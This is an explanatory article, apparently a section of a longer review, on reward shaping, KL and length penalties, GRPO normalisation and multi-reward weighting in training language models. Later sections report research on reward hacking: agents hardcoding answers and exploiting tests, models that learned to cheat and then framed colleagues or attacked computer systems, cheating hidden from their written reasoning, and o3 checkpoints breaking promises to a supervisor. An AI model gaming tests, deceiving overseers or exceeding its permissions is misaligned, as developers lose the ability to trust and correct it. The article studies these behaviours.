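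The vision-language models chose correctly 75% of the time for opening a microwave and 59% for pressing the button. For opening a drawer or a door, the two tasks with only slight gains, accuracy was about 48%, no better than always picking the first image. The larger model also picked the second image at least 80% of the time on all four of its tasks, regardless of which image came second.

Müller and Kudenko describe the method as resistant to reward hacking, where a system scores well on a reward without doing what its developers intended. The theorem supports this claim only for the added bonus. If the original reward has a loophole, potential-based shaping preserves it and may help the agent find it sooner.

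In a further test on opening the door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model's choices with labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. Labels that were right less than half the time tended to slow learning at first. But even when every label was wrong, the arm eventually learned the task and did better than with the original reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading bonus still made the arm explore more efficiently. Some of the benefit at higher accuracies may therefore also come from more efficient exploration, not from what the model recognised in the images.

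## How are rewards adjusted while language models are trained?

Developers rarely train a language model on its raw reward alone. They subtract penalties when the model drifts from the original or writes very long answers, add points for good intermediate steps, and rescale the scores. Most of these changes are not differences in potential, so they can change which answers earn the highest reward, and developers often intend this.

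### The penalty for drifting from the original model

A reward model learns from human judgements of a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The model being trained gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), and the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, gives it ρ(y|x). The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over answers from the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

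Suppose the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The best policy would always give A without the penalty, but with the penalty it makes each answer's probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). A's probability is then 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and almost 100% at β = 0.1.

The penalty therefore changes the best policy, and the invariance theorem does not apply. Ziegler and colleagues wanted this change because their labellers judged only the style of a text, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

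The other additions can also be tested by comparing their totals for different answers to the same prompt. If finished answers have a potential of zero, the bonuses from a potential function add up to the same total for every answer to a given prompt, so an addition that gives two of those answers different totals is not potential-based. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it would cancel any addition to an answer's total score that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

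### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they instead chose a target divergence and kept adjusting β:

error = (divergence − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

For a task that rewarded positive, happy text, the target divergence from the reference model was 10. If the divergence is 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 30, β still rises by only 2% because the error is clipped at 0.2, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. This rule keeps the divergence roughly constant and lets the objective differ between runs. On this task, human judges preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time.

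A controller can also interfere with learning. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall midway through training because the model had diverged so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Training without the penalty reached a higher reward, but the model diverged much more.

More recent work adjusts β for each example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but it still uses β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β for each pair by estimating how a slightly different β would change the model's preference between the two answers. The paper reports better results than existing methods on general chatbot tests.

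Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the final answer, because such a rule, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the language model changes. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* (2025) removed it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *UloRL* (2025) did the same.

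### Length penalties

Training needs a limit on the length of answers, and developers usually penalise any answer that the limit cuts off. This can punish sound reasoning just for being long. DAPO's developers first tried ignoring the cut-off answers, then added a penalty that grows gradually:

- up to 16,384 tokens, the penalty is 0;
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, it is (16,384 − length) / 4,096;
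- beyond 20,480 tokens, it is −1.

They added this to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer within the limit always scores higher than a wrong one. But the penalty depends on the length of the finished answer, so it does not meet the condition for a potential-based bonus and can change the best policy. Suppose a model can solve a problem 60% of the time in 16,000 tokens or 70% of the time in 18,432 tokens. Without the penalty, the longer attempt has the higher expected reward, 0.4 against 0.2. With the penalty, its expected reward falls to −0.1, below that of the shorter, less accurate attempt.

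Ignoring cut-off answers raised DAPO's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. The gradual penalty, added after another change, raised it from 38% to 41%. That three-point gain equals about one more problem solved on the test, although the developers averaged the score over 32 attempts.

Training can also influence answer length without an explicit length penalty. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 1,000-token answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers and short correct ones. This bias may explain some of the growth in answer length that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

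Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older reinforcement learning method whose published objective doesn't include it. Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in a group of answers, which added one point to its AIME score and made training more stable.

### Rewards for individual steps

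A single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't show which part went wrong, so a process reward model scores each step. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe two main ways to get training data for it. People can judge every step, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, or a program can estimate a step's value by having the model complete the solution several times from that point. The second way is cheaper, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that its labels are often worse.

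*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compared step rewards with an ordinary reward model on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on a maths test rose from 44.5% to 50.2%, averaged over three runs.

Chu added up the step scores to get the final reward. A sum like this can favour answers with more steps. When it does, the step rewards are not potential-based, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged.

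Developers could build a safe version from the same information. They would define the potential of a partial solution as the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from there, and reward only changes in that chance. The table shows two solutions to the same problem. The potential returns to zero at the end of each.

| Solution | Potential at each stage | Bonuses | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
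| Ends correctly | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Ends wrongly | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | +0.2, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.3 |

Both totals are −0.3, so padding a solution with extra steps gains nothing. The individual bonuses still help the model learn, because the second solution loses 0.4 at the step where the mistake occurs. But training has to apply each bonus to its own step, because if it adds them into one score per answer, subtracting the group's mean removes the bonuses.

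### Bounding the reward model's scores

If training pushes a reward model's score very high, the score often stops reflecting quality. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r is the score of the new answer and r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference model. The result can be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the new answer is 2 points ahead, and 0.993 when it is 5 points ahead. Going from 5 to 10 points ahead adds less than 0.007.

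Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the prompts. They then used another language model to judge it on two tests. The first compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length, and the second, MT-Bench, rated its conversations.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
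| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When models were trained on the unchanged score, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. But simple rescaling did nearly as well as PAR, even though it doesn't make the reward level off, so the exact shape of the curve may matter less than the two principles suggest.

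The unshaped baseline was also weak because the comparison used a β of only 0.005. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the collapse. PAR did little to improve the best model saved during a run. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so stopping training at the right moment matters less. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, and one of the four base models tested, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse even with unchanged scores.

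PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help mainly by making that prediction easier. They prove that if the reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the variance of the returns is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use a γ of 0.999, which makes that limit a million, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

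PAR is not potential-based, because it changes the gaps between answers to the same prompt. It keeps their order, so the highest-scoring answer would remain the best if there were no divergence penalty, but with the penalty, the best policy changes. At β = 1, moving from 5 to 10 points ahead multiplies an answer's relative weight in the best policy by 148 under the raw scores, but raises it by only 0.7% under PAR. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't apply to PAR, and developers wouldn't want it to, since keeping the best policy unchanged would also preserve the reward model's mistakes.

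### Combining several rewards

Developers often want answers that are correct, safe, clear and short, and may have a separate reward for each quality. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Chu's experiments included one with five reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, reasoning and fluency. The choice of weights can decide which answer is best:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
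|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Adding another reward to the sum can have the same effect, as happened with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of these changes are potential-based, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues proposed dynamic reward weighting, which adapts the weights during training. One version gives more reward when the model reaches a new and better compromise between the goals, and another computes the weights from the gradients of the separate rewards. They reported better compromises than with fixed weights on maths tasks, in fewer training steps. But an adaptive rule could move the weights from one column of the table to the other during a run, reversing which answer training favours.

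Normalisation also affects how rewards combine. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two 0-or-1 rewards. If one answer scores 1 on a single reward and the other scores 0 on both, the totals are 1 and 0. If the better answer scores 1 on both rewards, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, so the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases. GDPO, a 2026 method, normalises each reward separately before adding them up, so the better answer's advantage is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, before a final rescaling across the batch.

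Normalising each reward separately can create a different imbalance. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and seven of the eight use the required format. The correctness part of the advantage is 1 or −1, but the format part is 0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the one that fails. If the answer that fails on format is correct, its total advantage is −1.65, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.62. Training therefore pushes harder against the correct answer, even though both answers earned one point and the developers weighted the two rewards equally.

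### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The same imbalance arises between prompts when there is only one reward. The group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore gain weight that the developers never set, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps only the reward minus the mean. Murphy points out that, apart from a constant factor, this is the same as an existing method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

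Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards when the advantages are divided by it, and to its square when they are not. Both quantities are largest when half the answers are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the GRPO formula as giving the strongest signal on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but that is true only of the advantages of individual answers. The table gives each update as a share of the update from an evenly split group, assuming that the gradients of right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in every group.

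| Correct answers | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 8 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 of 8 | 66% | 44% |
| 1 of 64 | 25% | 6% |

Prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time produce the largest updates with or without the division, but the division makes the gap between them and other prompts smaller. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known success rates, the division raises the share of the training signal that comes from prompts with very high or very low success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

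With large groups, this division changes the training objective from the average success rate p to the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 6% then counts about three times as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. This is a distortion if the developers care only about average accuracy, but it may help if they want the model to learn its hardest problems. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

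Neither choice is potential-based shaping, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. A model that could answer every prompt perfectly would be optimal under both objectives, but if a model must do worse on some prompts to do better on others, its best policy can differ between the two.

The two methods are hard to compare fairly because removing the division by the standard deviation also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one answer is correct, the advantage shrinks nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Part of any difference between the methods may therefore come from the effective learning rate. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO used fewer tokens while reasoning equally well, but Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length,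 which more likely explains the shorter answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also does not correct an error that comes from small groups. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of about 4.4, but in a group of eight it can never exceed 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard problems, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it. Some recent papers still use the division, including *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

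### Learning the shaping function in advance

In July 2026, Chu proposed learning the addition to the reward from many tasks before reinforcement learning begins. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network Φ that takes numerical representations of a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training on 64 auxiliary tasks encourages Φ to do three things:

- help the total reward rank preferred answers above rejected ones;
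- spread the rewards out;
- stay close to a sum of differences in potential.

Chu then freezes the network and adds 0.3 · Φ to the ordinary reward, so the added reward is a fixed function while the language model trains.

| Base reward | Win rate without MeRLa | With MeRLa | Maths accuracy without MeRLa | With MeRLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 84.3% | 90.8% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
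| Step rewards | 87.1% | 91.3% | 50.2% | 55.8% |
| Five combined rewards | 88.5% | 92.0% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

These gains are large, but they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, with three runs per setting. Chu also claims that MeRLa leaves the best policy unchanged, apart from a small error because Φ is only approximately potential-based. That claim doesn't follow, because nothing in Chu's formula sets the potential of a finished answer to zero. Φ can therefore raise one answer above another, and the first part of its training encourages this. MeRLa fails the test for a potential-based bonus, so the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

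The results also suggest that Φ added different amounts to different answers to the same prompt. Chu trained the models in the table with GRPO, using one total reward per answer. If Φ had added the same amount to every answer to a prompt, subtracting the group's mean would have removed it, and MeRLa could not have raised the scores.

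## Why can a changed objective produce behaviour nobody intended?

When developers combine several rewards in a weighted sum, a small change in one weight can change which policy is best. Suppose they reward a language model for accuracy and for users' approval, and the model can learn either of two policies. Policy A corrects users who are wrong, and scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval. Policy B tells users what they want to hear, and scores 0.6 and 0.95. If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on approval, the total rewards are

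A: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

B: 0.6w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.35w

Policies A and B earn the same reward at w = 0.6. At 0.61, A earns 0.744 and B earns 0.7365. At 0.59, A earns 0.736 and B earns 0.7435. Lowering the weight from 0.61 to 0.59 reduces the accuracy of the highest-reward policy from 0.9 to 0.6. The highest available reward falls only from 0.744 to 0.7435, so developers who watched only the total would see almost no change.

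### How a divergence penalty softens the switch

With the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(reward/β). If we treat A and B as two ways of answering the same prompt, the odds of A against B are

(odds under the reference model) · e^(0.75(w − 0.6)/β)

because 0.75(w − 0.6) is the gap between their rewards. This expression changes smoothly with w, so the best policy moves gradually from mostly A to mostly B. The table shows how often it gives answer A if the reference model gives each answer half the time.

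| Weight on accuracy | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.61 | 100% | 68% | 52% |
| 0.59 | 0% | 32% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

At β = 0.1, moving the weight from 0.61 to 0.59 lowers average accuracy only from 0.756 to 0.744.

The reference model also affects where the switch happens. If it gives answer B only 1% of the time, then at β = 0.01 the weight on accuracy has to fall below about 0.54 before B becomes the more likely answer. At β = 0.1, no weight makes B the more likely answer. Developers who drop the penalty, as DAPO's developers did, lose this protection.

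GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the switch sharper. If all A answers earn one reward and all B answers earn another, a group split evenly between them gets the same advantages whether the two rewards differ by 0.15 or 0.0075. In practice, rewards also vary among answers of the same kind, which weakens this effect.

Restoring the old weight may not restore the old model, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model produces, and by then the model may almost never produce answer A.

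### When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy reward can never lead to reward hacking. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

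Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, a reward for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rewarding every room equally can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth only 2 points, equal rewards don't reverse any of the owner's preferences.

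This robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms. When the policies can include random choices, the safe cases disappear. Suppose a true reward and a proxy give these values:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Best 65% of the time, worst 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, but the mixture scores higher than the middling policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy. A mixture like this exists whenever the two rewards place the middling policy at different relative positions between the worst and the best.

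Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can make one random choice and keep to it, and a more technical argument for policies that choose again at every step. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. However, for any finite set of policies that behave differently from one another, there is an unhackable proxy that does not give them all the same value and ranks them differently from the true reward.

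The theorem also applies to an old objective and a new one. Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense because it keeps the ranking of all policies. But if a new weight changes the ranking at all, and neither reward is constant, it reverses the order of at least two policies.

Training may never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find it. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

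*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what developers usually worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. If the developers care only about accuracy and the original model scores 0.7, moving to policy B counts as hacking because accuracy falls to 0.6, while moving to policy A does not.

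### Wrong weights and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often flawed proxy rewards cause harm. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward separately.

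| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights caused trouble less often than wrong measures, although nine proxies are too few to establish a general rate. The count may also understate the harm. One Atari proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Pan and colleagues list it as harmless, but in a separate test, longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

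One of the abrupt changes occurred in a task where cars join a highway. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the far more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars never completed their trips.

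The example with two policies suggests why such a change can be sudden. At a weight of 0.5, policy B earns 0.775 and policy A earns 0.70. A model too weak to learn B settles on A, so the reward appears to work. A stronger model trained on the same reward can find B. Weights that developers tested on a small model may therefore be unsafe for a larger one.

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy correlated well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in nearly every case, including several where the true reward fell. Every proxy stayed the same throughout training, so these experiments are evidence about fixed bad objectives and don't show what happens when developers change an objective midway.

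MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents now often write the expected answers directly into their code or exploit the tests that check their work, sometimes despite instructions not to. MIRI campaigns on the risks of AI, but developers' own reports describe similar behaviour. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, which is no longer a fair description.

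*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited a set of small test worlds from 2017 and found that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures. It calls them a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. The theorem supports this insofar as it shows that almost every proxy can be hacked, but it does not show how often models will do so.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

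A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start behaving badly on others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is more than a set of local bugs once a model can reason about how others evaluate it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

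One mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that it may use the cheat. The reward stays the same, but the model no longer has to disobey its instructions to earn it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere.

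Outsiders have no access to Anthropic's model or its training environments, so researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They used DAPO on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

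When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them at most settings of the divergence penalty. When the models knew about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over six evaluations. The table shows the four runs in which models learned to cheat from documents alone. It gives separate results for the evaluation that contributed most to the average, which tests whether a model will frame a colleague.

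| Run | All six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the average therefore comes from a single evaluation. The increase was significant for the 32-billion-parameter model but less clear for the smaller one, which had also become slightly more misaligned when the loopholes were closed. In further runs that combined documents and prompts by mistake, three models became more misaligned, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned.

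These results differ from Anthropic's in two other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that training on the documents alone did not increase misalignment. At AISI, it significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, so cheating during training cannot account for all the misalignment in those models. AISI's test of inoculation prompting also seemed to contradict Anthropic's, because the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment. When a reader raised this under Golechha and colleagues' post, the person who replied agreed that the data were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

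The divergence penalty did not reliably prevent cheating either. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A penalty that softens the effect of a bad reward might therefore also make cheating harder to detect for developers who look for it by reading that reasoning.

A later Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's own environments known to be hackable. In simulated evaluations with a clear grader, the trained model took harmful actions to raise its score, including unauthorised attacks on computer systems. The starting model never carried out such attacks. Where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned, so ordinary behavioural tests revealed little.

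Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to real security incidents in 2026. Comparing a model with its starting point can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extensive additional reinforcement learning, so AISI's runs with the loopholes closed are useful. Neither study changed its reward during training. AISI varied the strength of the divergence penalty, but only between runs.

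### Does the model follow its grader or its developers?

A model can earn high rewards because it does what its developers want, or because it does what it predicts its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

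To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one thing, such as double quotation marks in code, and someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each choice appeared when the documents said the grader preferred it.

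Naming a second party matters because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that aimed to please users might act as if users shared it.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little.

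In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The 9% is the more striking result because it shows that a belief about the grader was enough to make the model mostly keep its promise. Its honesty would then depend on whether it kept that belief.

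Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they stress that neither cheating nor reward-seeking implies the other, since a model can learn a narrow trick without reasoning about rewards.

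This experiment changed the model's beliefs about the objective but not the objective itself. It is still relevant to changed objectives, because a model that acts on what it thinks the grader rewards could change its behaviour as soon as it learns that the objective has changed, before any further training. But the evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that released models receive.

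### Opponents as a moving curriculum

The task can also change while the reward stays the same. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned points when the seekers could not see any of them, and the seekers earned points when they could see at least one hider. As each team improved, the other faced a harder task, so the agents learned from a curriculum that nobody had designed.

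The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Some later strategies depended on flaws in the simulated physics. For example, seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to a shelter.

In another case that Pan and colleagues cite from the same work, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Like the bicycle agent that rode in circles, they maximised the reward as written. Adding a penalty closed that loophole, but the developers had to know about it first, and a curriculum driven by opponents keeps pushing agents towards strategies nobody has seen before.

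### What earlier objectives leave behind

In research on forgetting, the objective does change during training, usually because one set of examples replaces another. The three-parameter linear model from the section on deep networks shows what can happen. Starting from zero, it reached (2, −1, 1) when trained to predict 3 from the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 from the input (0, 1, 1).

Suppose we first train the model to predict 4 from the input (0, 0, 1), which takes the parameters to (0, 0, 4), and then switch to the other two examples. The parameters end at about (0.67, −2.33, 2.33). The model fits both new examples perfectly, as before, but its prediction for the old example has fallen from 4 to 2.33. A model trained only on the new examples would predict 1. Training on the second objective has therefore erased more than half of the effect of the first, and the rest remains however long training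 continues.

Keeping the old example in the second stage, even with a small weight, would prevent this, because three parameters can fit all three examples. Developers often similarly mix older data into later training. This is harder when they no longer have the old data, or when the old and new objectives conflict.

Earlier training can also do harm even when the model forgets nothing. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained on the whole dataset from the start, but they made more errors on new images. Both groups had the same final objective, and the first half of the data was used throughout, so the difference came from the earlier stage. Ash and Adams removed most of this gap by shrinking the network's parameters and adding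 a little noise to them before the second stage.

The same concern applies to curricula that begin with a small pool of examples. However, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found no large penalty from enlarging the pool gradually, whereas Ash and Adams trained to convergence on the first half of the data before adding the second. The penalty may therefore depend heavily on how long a network trains on the narrow objective.

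A network that goes through many changes of objective can gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With standard methods, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a linear model. Resetting a small share of the least-used units throughout training preserved the network's ability to learn. Language models go through far fewer changes of objective, so the result is stronger evidence that this mechanism exists than that it causes problems in current practice.

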